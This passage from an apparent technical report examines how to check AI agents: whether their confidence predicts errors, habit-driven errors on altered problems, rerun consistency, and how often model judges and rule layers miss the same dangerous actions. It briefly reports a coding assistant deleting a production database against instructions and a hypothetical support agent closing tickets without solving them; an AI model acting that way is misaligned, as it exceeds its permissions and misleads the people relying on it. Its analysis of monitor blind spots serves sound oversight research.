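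If this is right, it undermines much of how people decide what to check. An auditor with time to check 50 of 1,000 invoices picks those in foreign currencies, the new clerk's work and anything a colleague marked as doubtful. If an agent's errors are scattered and unmarked, this selection would do no better than a random sample, and her confidence in the easy invoices would be unjustified.

Schneier and Sanders also concede that models make several humanlike errors. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, as it can change people's answers in polls. Models tend to guess familiar place names, much as people say whatever comes to mind first. Some lose track of facts in the middle of a long document. Some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as claiming that the request is a joke, would also work on a person. Schneier and Sanders accept that the existing defences apply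 to these errors.

Their essay offers examples rather than measurements, and it dates from January 2025. Its claims that model errors come without warning and that they don't cluster can both be tested.

### Does a model's stated confidence predict error?

An agent's stated confidence helps a checker choose what to inspect only if it tends to be higher for correct work than for errors, a property called discrimination. Good calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the success rate, is not enough. Suppose an agent handles 100 payments, gets 70 right and reports 70% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but the checker can't use its confidence to tell the 30 bad payments from the 70 good ones.

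In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured calibration and discrimination in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by asking each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on 26 customer-service benchmark tasks with verified answers. But it hadn't noticeably improved on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, and it was worse in some of the newest models. So it is no longer generally true that agents are just as confident when wrong, though it is still close to true for some kinds of work.

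The coding results are less encouraging. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. A separate session of the same model reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The table's last column shows the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

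| Model | Tasks it solved | Average estimate by the reviewer | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

If a team had accepted any code that the reviewer rated at 70% or more, 72% of the failures in this experiment would have gotten through. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced that to 45%, which is still a poor miss rate for a reviewer working alone. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates by 0.12 on failed code and 0.11 on good code, so it made the reviewer more pessimistic without making it better at telling the two apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more on failed code than on good code, but with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

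Doubt during the work was no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three-quarters. The estimates fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38), so a rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones.

Clutter in the context also affects confidence. According to *Reasoning Shift*, models gave the same reasoning a higher confidence score when other material surrounded it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' reports of agent failures, classified 237 of them (3.6%) as unwarranted certainty. That share doesn't measure how often agents are too certain, because people tend to report the failures that annoy them.

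A model's internal activity may predict whether it will succeed better than its written output does. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from the numerical activity inside three small open models as they worked on command-line, database and Python tasks. These predictions were consistently better than those based on the models' output. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services normally don't have. Another approach is to train the model to forecast its own success more accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for accurately stating, during a task, how likely the whole run is to succeed.

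For now, a designer could reasonably use an agent's low confidence as a reason to review a case, if tests on that agent's own work show that low confidence predicts errors. High confidence isn't a good enough reason to skip the check.

### When a familiar answer overrides the instruction

The second claim, that model errors don't cluster, looks weaker. The best evidence against it is about habit, which is also the best candidate for a cause of error that people and models share.

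Reason called errors "strong but wrong" when a well-practised routine takes over in a situation that calls for something else, as with the bus driver who took a double-decker under the low bridge on his usual route. In the related Einstellung effect, people keep using a familiar method after the problem has changed. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) attributes this effect to familiar strategies staying more active in memory and coming to mind more easily. Norman explained the driver who forgot the fish in a similar way.

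Language models might do something similar for a different reason. They learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, so common sequences influence them more than rare ones. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would therefore do better when the right answer is a common string of text than when it is a rare one, even in tasks with a single correct answer, such as forming an acronym from a list of words. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did much better than earlier models on many of the tests but showed the same pattern.

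Newer experiments take a well-known problem and change the detail that decides the answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. The researchers gave both versions of the riddles to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 people, who each answered six questions.

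| | Real riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from finding a trick where there was none. The researchers also measured memorisation by testing how well each model could recite a riddle from its opening words. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is strong evidence that remembering the familiar answer led to errors on the altered riddles.

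The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no memorised answer to resist. The results therefore don't show that people are less prone to habit than the models. A fairer comparison with Reason's errors would use people who had heard the original riddle many times. The results also may not apply to these models when they use extended reasoning, which the test didn't include.

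The evidence on whether extended reasoning helps is mixed. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested 164 altered problems, 84 from mathematics and 80 based on famous puzzles. Four of their models could run with extended reasoning on or off, which gives a fairly clean comparison. These are the shares of correct answers on the puzzles:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
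|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |

One puzzle starts with a pair of rabbits that are "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model read the phrase but decided it must mean temporarily infertile, and calculated the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the well-known version of the puzzle. A model judge found that Qwen3-32B's early reasoning reflected the altered conditions in 96% of its attempts, but only 37% of the attempts ended in the right answer.

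*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compared classic probability puzzles with modified ones, including a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the contestant should keep the first door. Several models still gave the famous answer, to switch. Models running without active reasoning did worst overall. The two results may be compatible. Jang and colleagues had mostly made their puzzles trivially easy, so a long chain of reasoning could do little but add complications, whereas a probability problem requires some working out. The models also come from different generations.

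The pattern seen with riddles also appears in more practical work, such as medical diagnosis. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the key findings, so that the correct diagnosis changes. Even systems with high accuracy on the first description often gave the same diagnosis for the second. GPT-5 ignored the key symptom altogether in over 35% of its errors. A doctor who diagnoses flu during an epidemic and misses a case of meningitis makes the same kind of mistake. A language model wrote the altered cases, but four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them.

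These errors do cluster in cases that closely resemble a common one but differ in a detail that matters. Schneier and Sanders are right that an auditor who looks at obviously hard cases will miss them. For example, a supplier might send a statement marked "already paid, for your records" in the same layout as its invoices. A person would easily understand it, but an agent that has paid hundreds of that supplier's invoices might well pay it too.

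A team can measure this on its own work with the method that Chen and colleagues used. It takes ordinary cases, changes one decisive detail in each, and counts only the pairs in which the agent handled the ordinary version correctly:

bias trap rate = (altered cases that got the old answer) / (pairs with a correct answer to the ordinary case)

If the agent handles 90 of 100 ordinary invoices correctly and treats 27 of the altered versions of those 90 as though nothing had changed, the rate is 30%.

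The resemblance to human habit is more useful for finding errors than for preventing them. Norman's driver meant to buy fish and would have turned off if a passenger had reminded him at the junction. The model in the rabbit puzzle had the instruction in its prompt but reasoned its way to disregarding it. Its error was closer to a mistake than a slip, because its plan rested on a wrong idea of what the user meant. Reminders therefore helped only partly. Qwen3-32B scored 30% on the 34 altered competition problems. Adding a note that the question contained no typing errors and that the model should follow it as written raised the score to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording. Cutting the reasoning short raised it to 51%, but lowered the score on the original problems from 73% to 29%.

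A second opinion may not help much either if the second model learned the same famous answer. Comparing the decisive detail with a record, for example by looking up the invoice number in the list of payments made, doesn't have this weakness.

### The objection from safety science

Some safety researchers would say that this discussion looks at the wrong thing. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, has argued that "human error" is a judgement people make once they know the outcome. After an accident, they call a shortcut an error even if it gets the work done on most days and is usually called efficient. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, starts an investigation from the error and asks why the action made sense to the person at the time. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, sees accidents as failures to control a whole system, including its design and management, and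 thinks blaming the operator tends to end the search for causes too early.

Explaining an agent's mistake by naming its error category can also be circular. In "The agent dropped the instruction because it had a lapse", "had a lapse" only restates that the agent dropped the instruction.

The objection is strong for agents. Rabanser and colleagues mention a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. As with the PocketOS deletion, the assistant's access matters more than how the error is classified, because removing its ability to delete live data would have prevented the loss whether the error was a lapse or a violation.

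A label can still help to sort cases even if it doesn't explain them. Reason put much of the blame on latent conditions but still separated slips from mistakes. The distinction also affects what a check needs. Comparing each payment with the agent's stated plan is worthwhile if most of the wrong payments are slips, but if most are mistakes, the designer needs an outside record. A team with 200 failures and time to investigate only 20 also needs a way to group them, and "wrong payment" is too broad a category.

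Where one fix covers every label, as with the power to delete a database, the team should make it without waiting for the classification.

Investigators can often restore the context in which an agent made an error, shorten it or move the dropped instruction to the end, and see whether the error goes away. This means they can treat "lapse" as a guess about the cause that a test can prove wrong. Dekker's accident investigators can't run such a test, because they can't put a pilot back in the same cockpit with the same memories and change one instrument.

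## Rerunning a task to see whether the error repeats

The log of a single failed run can't show whether the error is repeatable or variable. To find out, someone has to give the agent the same task again, preferably many times.

### How to run the test

1. Pick tasks with a known correct result, including the one that failed.
2. Save the starting state (files, database records, unread emails) and restore it before every run.
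3. Keep the model version, instructions and tools the same.
4. Run each task the same number of times, and discard runs that failed for reasons outside the agent, such as a crashed server.
5. Sort the tasks into those the agent always solved, sometimes solved and never solved.
6. Where a task failed more than once, compare the wrong actions.

The reset in step 2 matters because an agent's actions change the task. If the first run pays an invoice, then without a reset the second run starts with the invoice already paid, and the right action is to do nothing.

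Step 6 is easy to skip because most benchmarks record only success or failure. Suppose an agent processes the same invoice five times and fails each time, picking the wrong account twice, the wrong currency twice and the wrong amount once. The task counts as "never solved", but no single error occurred in every run.

The number of runs limits what the test can show. An agent that fails five times out of five might still succeed on nearly half of all attempts, since an agent with a 55% failure rate would fail all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, thirty failures out of thirty would put the failure rate at roughly 90% or more. If an agent makes a rarer error, such as dropping a digit in one run out of twenty, there is a 77% chance that the error won't appear in five runs.

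### What pass^k measures

The three-way sort in step 5 comes from Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, who studied agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. They also used a measure called pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeded in c of its n runs on a task, the estimate for that task is:

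pass^k = (ways to choose k runs from the c successes) / (ways to choose k runs from all n)

For an agent that solved a task in 8 of 10 runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. When k equals the number of runs, pass^k is the share of tasks that the agent solved in every run.

Developers often report pass@k instead, which is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. This is sensible when there is a way to identify a successful attempt, as when a programmer keeps whichever version passes reliable tests. It is a poor measure for an agent that pays invoices unattended, because every attempt has consequences.

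### When a majority vote helps

Two hypothetical agents are each wrong 20% of the time. The first makes variable errors and has a 20% chance of failing on each run of any task, independent of its other runs. The second makes repeatable errors and always fails on the same 20% of tasks. A team runs each agent five times per task and accepts the majority answer.

| | Variable errors | Repeatable errors |
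|---|---|---|
| Success rate in a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Solved at least once in five runs (pass@5) | 99.97% | 80% |
| Solved in all five runs (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |
| Majority vote of five is wrong | 5.8% | 20% |

For the agent with variable errors, the vote fails only when three, four or five runs go wrong on the same task:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

For the other agent, all five runs agree on every task, so the vote changes nothing.

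The vote helps the agent with the lower pass^5, so a low pass^k alone doesn't show that a failure repeats. A low score can come from tasks that fail on every run, or from errors spread across so many tasks that few succeed on every run. The number of failed runs for each task shows which is happening.

The split into bias and variance does the same job in one number. Score each failure as 1 and each success as 0. For a task that fails in a share q of runs:

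average error = bias² + variance = q² + q(1 − q)

With variable errors, the chance of an error, q, is 0.2 on every task, so bias² is 0.04, variance is 0.16, and variance makes up 80% of the error. With repeatable errors, q is 1 on a fifth of the tasks and 0 on the rest, so the average error is still 0.2, but all of it is bias.

A majority vote can also increase the error rate, because it favours the most common answer. If the agent gives the same wrong answer in 60% of runs, a majority vote over five runs will be wrong 68% of the time. Such an error is variable, since some runs avoid it, but adding more runs to the vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

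### The split in *The Hot Mess of AI*

Real models fall somewhere between the two invented agents. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is variance. Their safety question was whether very capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently, like a "hot mess". Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if none is.

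They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, three commercial models from 2025, along with the Qwen3 family of open models, on several kinds of task:

| Task | What the researchers compared across samples |
|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), both multiple choice | The probability given to each option |
| SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes reported bugs in real software | Which unit tests the code passed |
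| Questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals | The option chosen, or how much free-text answers varied |
| A synthetic task for small models that the researchers trained themselves | The distance from the known best answer |

The experiments generally used at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, these came from ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three samples per set. So some of the variance on those benchmarks comes from changes in the prompt, and a team that reruns exactly the same input might see less.

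The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or, on coding tasks, took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To control for it, the researchers split each question's samples at the median length. Variance still made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. Splitting SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave the same result.

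This rules out differences between questions, but it doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency. A model may reason longer in the runs where it has started to go wrong. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of variance for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chance to backtrack and correct itself.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of size on variance's share of those errors depended on question difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, the share fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so the share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In the synthetic task, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curve. Greater size again reduced bias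 much faster than variance, so the larger models seem to have learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

The experiment most relevant to voting used o4-mini on GPQA. The researchers collected 320 answers to each question and averaged the model's probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, and bias didn't change:

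error after averaging = bias² + variance / E

Suppose bias² and variance are each 0.10, for a total error of 0.20. Averaging five answers reduces the total to 0.12, and averaging 32 reduces it to about 0.103. Most of the benefit comes from the first few reruns, and no number of reruns gets the error below 0.10.

#### What the results leave open

The share of error due to variance doesn't measure how much error there is. A model can improve and still have a higher share of variance if its repeatable errors disappear faster than the random ones. Someone designing a check needs both the share and the total amount of error, since even a small share of bias may mean many wrong payments.

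The tasks also had known targets, such as a correct option or a set of tests, because bias is undefined without one. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks had a badly specified goal. They worry that bias from a badly specified goal would come to dominate as models get better at everything else. Many workplace agents have such goals. If a company rewards its agent for closing support tickets, the agent may learn to close them without solving the problem, and this study wouldn't have detected that.

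The paper also makes a broader forecast, which goes beyond its measurements, that advanced AI will tend to fail in ways that don't reflect any stable goal. For example, the support agent might skip a different step each time it hurries to close a ticket, so its failures would look scattered even though they all came from the same aim. The commercial models also date from 2025, and only SWE-bench involved an agent taking actions, so more recent evidence from agents is more useful to someone checking an agent today.

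### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues ran their 15 models five times on each task. They scored consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Scores were low for all the models, including recent ones, which means many failures appeared in only some of a task's runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to do a task.

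They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Results still varied, because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing, and one different word can change what an agent does next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also removed the variation between batches for three small open models. The share of tasks solved three times in a row rose for two of the models but fell from 22% to 17% for the third. Removing randomness doesn't make an agent reliable, and it can make the agent repeat the same bad choice.

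The main results come from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It solved about 42% in some runs but not others, and never solved the remaining 22%.

Both kinds of failure occur. In a separate set of three runs, the GPT-5 agent succeeded 57.6% of the time. If every task had been equally likely to succeed, the agent would have solved only 19% of them in all three runs (0.576³). It solved 45%, so its failures were heavily concentrated in particular tasks. A team can make this comparison with its own data by raising its average success rate to the power k and checking how far pass^k, the share of tasks solved in all k runs, exceeds the result.

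Some of the variation had a cause that someone could fix. The instructions for certain tasks allowed several readings, and the agent might choose differently each time. The researchers rewrote these instructions to state what counted as success. They also tried letting the agent retry up to five times after a failure, either without an explanation or with feedback on what it had got wrong. The table shows the share of tasks solved three times running:

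| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retry without explanation | Retry with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 58% | 56% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36% | 38% | 50% | 63% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, clearer instructions helped about as much as up to five retries. Both gains are probably larger than a real user would see, because the instructions were rewritten using the benchmark's scoring code and the retries depended on knowing that the run had failed. Users often have neither the scoring code nor that knowledge. Still, an intermittent failure isn't necessarily random, so it is worth checking whether the instructions have a second meaning before running the task again.

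Exact reruns may also make an agent look more consistent than it will be in use. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, the share of tasks that Claude solved three times in a row fell from 61% to 56%.

#### Half the tasks ever passed were passed every time

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tested whether an agent that passed a benchmark task would pass it again. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time, so half of those successes were unreliable. It failed the other 63 tasks on all five runs.

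To check that the variation came from the agent, the researchers also ran the benchmark's scoring program five times on the same saved output. The program returned the same verdict each time on all 108 tasks in the wider study.

Most of the instability came from a few tasks whose scores changed a lot between runs, while scores on a typical task barely changed. Differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variance in scores. Both tasks the agent always passes and tasks it always fails add to that figure, so it doesn't measure the share of error that repeats.

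Five runs of each task are enough to show that an agent is inconsistent, but not to measure precisely how inconsistent it is. In the 87-task campaign, 25% of tasks moved between the pass, partial and fail bands over five runs. In a second campaign, which used 50 of the same tasks and the same configuration, 46% did.

The problem persists in newer models. The researchers also examined five runs per task from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks graded pass or fail. The share of tasks that passed in some runs and failed in others ranged from 27% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. When Opus 5.5 passed one of these unstable tasks in its first run, it passed an average of about 2.7 of the five runs.

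#### A failure that does repeat

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of repeatable error. It tested 13 recent models on 97 tasks in industrial quality control, where an early result decides whether the next analysis makes sense. For example, if a control chart shows that a factory process is unstable, the agent should look for the cause before it calculates how well the process meets its specification, because that calculation assumes a stable process.

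In 18 of the tasks the agent had to change course in this way. Eleven of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on these tasks, meaning they didn't solve any of them in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on two. A low pass^k alone doesn't show whether an agent fails a task every time or only sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass^3 of zero but solved two of the 18 tasks at least once, so its failures on those two were variable. Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and at least four others also had a pass^3 of zero, and they didn't solve any of the tasks even once in three attempts.

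The agents' actions are better evidence. Of 234 first attempts at these tasks, only six followed the right path, and 216 made the same calculation after the chart had ruled it out. In a follow-up with three attempts at each of 32 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's decisions were right in some attempts and wrong in others on only 4% of tasks, and DeepSeek-v4-pro's on 14%. Astra was right only 21% of the time when it should have stopped or changed course, so a vote among its attempts would mostly have confirmed its errors.

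Changing the instructions worked better than rerunning could have. When the researchers told Astra that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the job, it made the right decision in 70% of the cases where it should have stopped. But it also stopped more often when it should have carried on, which lowered its accuracy in those cases from 81% to 70%. The same permission did not help DeepSeek-v4-pro, which improved from 19% to 44% only when the instructions stated the rule itself.

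The strict scoring makes the failure look more harmful than it was. An agent failed if it ran the forbidden calculation at all, even if it left the result out of its report. Experts reviewed 32 such failures across the benchmark and found that 17 of the reports relied on the invalid evidence. The other 15 withheld the result or used an acceptable substitute, so a check of only the final report would have had nothing to catch in roughly half of these cases.

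### What a retry or a vote can remove

A retry can fix an error that appears only in some runs, but something must first detect the failure so that it's clear which run to repeat. If a program rejects a payment because the amount doesn't match the purchase order, the agent can try again and will probably get the amount right.

A vote doesn't need the signal, but it does need answers that software can compare. Account numbers are easy to compare, but five versions of a computer program will nearly always differ, even if all of them work. The right answer also has to be the most common one, and a team can establish that only by testing on cases where it knows the answer.

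Neither method removes an error that the agent makes every time, such as paying the Canadian supplier's invoice in US dollars. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to hold a payment for review, but agreement is weak evidence that the payment is right. Using a different model for some of the votes helps only if that model doesn't make the same error.

Both methods also work only if the bad runs can be thrown away. Hägele and colleagues call their own averaging result impractical for agents acting in the world, because the starting state usually can't be restored. Five test runs can each pay a supplier in a copy of the payment system, but in the live system they would send five payments.

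A team can avoid part of this problem by voting before the agent acts. The agent prepares the payment five times without sending it, a program compares the account and the amount, and only the agreed version goes out. Voting is harder in a long task because each step starts from the result of the one before. The team would have to hold a vote before every irreversible action, and five runs that had already taken different routes might have no comparable actions to vote on.

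Once an irreversible action has run, a retry can add a second error to the first. If a bank accepts a payment but its confirmation never arrives, the agent may assume the payment failed and try again, paying the supplier twice. Even a rare variable error matters when an action can't be undone. An agent that picks the wrong account in one run out of a hundred will usually make no mistakes in a five-run test, but it will misdirect about five of 500 live payments, and rerunning it won't recover the money.

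## Measuring how often two checks miss the same error

Rerunning an agent shows whether it repeats an error, but not whether the checker lets that error through. For that, a designer needs the checker's miss rate on the errors this particular agent makes:

wrong actions that go out = (agent's error rate) × (checker's miss rate on the agent's errors)

Suppose an agent gets 4% of payments wrong, and a model judge misses 5% of the errors in a general test set. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 0.2% of payments will go out wrong. But the test set may consist mostly of missing digits and wrong totals, while the agent's usual error is paying Canadian invoices in US dollars. If the judge misses 60% of the agent's actual errors, 2.4% of payments will go out wrong, twelve times the estimate.

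A team can measure this rate by counting how many of the agent's wrong actions the checker approves when the checker has the same information as in live use. The team has to find those wrong actions without the checker's help, because the checker will appear to miss nothing if the team learns only of the errors it flags. The team can find them by comparing a random sample of the agent's work with known correct answers. As with reruns, a small sample can easily hide a substantial miss rate.

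### The joint miss rate and φ

Adding a second check raises the same question again, because the new check may miss the errors that the first one misses. If p1 and p2 are the two solo miss rates, the joint miss rate is:

joint miss rate = p1p2 + φ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the rate that independence predicts, and the second corrects it for overlap. φ (phi) is the correlation between the two checks' misses. To calculate it, write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch beside each wrong action, in one column per check, and take the ordinary correlation between the columns. This gives the same result as rearranging the formula:

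φ = (joint miss rate − p1p2) / √(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

φ is 0 when the miss rates multiply, positive when misses coincide more often than that, and negative when they coincide less often. For two checks that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09. A φ of 0.3 therefore gives a joint miss rate of 3.7%, against 1% under independence.

A low φ can be misleading when the two miss rates differ a lot. φ can reach 1 only if both checks miss exactly the same cases, which requires equal miss rates. Otherwise, with p1 as the smaller rate, its maximum is:

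maximum φ = √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)))

For checks that miss 2% and 20% of errors, the maximum φ is 0.29. At that value the weaker check misses every error the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing, even though a correlation of 0.29 sounds modest. It helps to also report the share of one check's missed errors that the other misses too.

### Two older tools from reliability engineering

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone used language models. The beta factor, which Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls the standard treatment of common-cause failure, is the probability that whatever made one component fail also takes out the others. Suppose two backup pumps each fail on 1% of the occasions when they are needed, and a tenth of those failures come from a power supply they share. Beta is 0.1, and the chance that both pumps fail is roughly:

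joint failure rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.1% + 0.008% ≈ 0.11%

If failures were independent, the chance of a joint failure would be 0.01%, so the shared supply makes one about eleven times as likely. Beta is hard to estimate for someone checking an agent because it requires sorting failures by cause, and a count of joint misses doesn't show which had a common cause and which were coincidences.

The other tool, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), was designed for people. Guttmann and Swain set it out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. An analyst judges how closely two tasks are linked and picks one of five levels of dependence. The level determines the chance that the second task fails if the first has failed. In the formulas, k is the second task's error rate on its own. The last two columns treat the tasks as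 two checks that each miss 10% of errors.

| Level of dependence | Formula | Second check's miss rate after a first miss | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.23 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 10% |

The October 1980 draft of the handbook, on file at the US nuclear regulator (NRC), gives the same values rounded to two decimal places: 0.1, 0.15, 0.23, 0.55 and 1.0.

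The draft uses checking one's own tax return to show how to choose a level of dependence. Someone who adds up a column twice from top to bottom has high dependence and will probably repeat any error. Adding from bottom to top the second time reduces dependence to low, though they may still misread a handwritten 3 as an 8 both times. If they wait a day, the two additions are essentially independent. But they will probably read an ambiguous instruction on the form the same way the next day, so dependence for that error stays high or complete. If a tax firm prepares the return from the customer's records, dependence is complete for a false but believable expense, since the firm has nothing to compare it with. The draft also gives no credit for a second inspector of plant equipment if the pair has no checklist.

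The numbers behind the levels have much weaker support than the reasoning. The draft's method places low, moderate and high dependence at about 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance between k and 1. An earlier version used roughly 25%, 50% and 75%, but the handbook team dropped it because even low dependence gave results too far from independence. The draft describes the replacements as interim values. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026; a different Yang) reports that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades without a documented technical basis.

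Yang and Park also show how to estimate the degree of dependence from data:

degree of dependence = (second task's failure rate after a first failure − k) / (1 − k)

They tried this on student operators starting up a simulated reactor, and the degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100% across the eight pairs of actions they list as examples. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, so the method is more useful than the numbers. When two checks have the same solo miss rate, the degree of dependence equals φ. THERP's low, moderate and high levels then correspond to φ values of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5.

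In a newer NRC method, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the context of the second action, then recalculates that action's error probability. All these methods exist partly because plant operators rarely fail, so there are few joint failures to count. But a team can run two software checks on hundreds of known errors in an afternoon and count how many both miss.

### One rule layer and four model judges

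Yang measured how often two checks missed the same error, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, mostly commands and code. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough to block, 180 warranted only a warning, and 379 were safe. One check was the default rule layer in AgentTrust, Yang's system for intercepting agents' actions. It compares the text of an action with 174 written patterns. The other checks were four model judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, although an older model gave some of Opus's answers. Each check could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person for review. In the main count, Yang treated "allow" and "warn" as misses because both let the action go ahead.

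The judges saw each proposed action but not its description from the test set. A person had written those descriptions, and 126 of the 560 for dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer. In a side experiment on one part of the test set, a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, missed five dangerous actions without the descriptions and none with them. A team that builds its own test set could easily reveal answers in the same way by leaving an investigator's notes in the cases.

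Opus and Haiku each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. The table compares that pair with the rule layer and Opus.

| | Opus and Haiku | Rule layer and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Solo miss rates | 10.5% and 10.5% | 13.4% and 10.5% |
| Joint misses if independent | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Actual joint misses | 29 | 7 |
| Joint miss rate | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Share of the first check's misses that the second also missed | 49% | 9% |

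With independent misses, the two judges together would have let through 1.1% of the dangerous actions. They let through nearly five times as many. For the two judges, φ is:

φ = (0.0518 − 0.1054²) / (0.1054 × 0.8946) = 0.43

In THERP's terms, this is close to high dependence. The same calculation for the rule layer and Opus gives a φ of −0.02, which is practically zero.

Yang also converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers. If n independent checks each miss a share g of the errors, together they miss gⁿ. Taking g as the geometric mean of the checks' solo miss rates, Yang finds the n that would give the observed joint miss rate:

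n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Two judges: n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 1.32

Rule layer and Opus: n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.1188) = 2.06

By this measure, the second judge was worth about a third of an independent check. The 2.06 is slightly above 2 because there were seven joint misses, fewer than the 7.9 expected if errors were independent, but this difference is well within chance.

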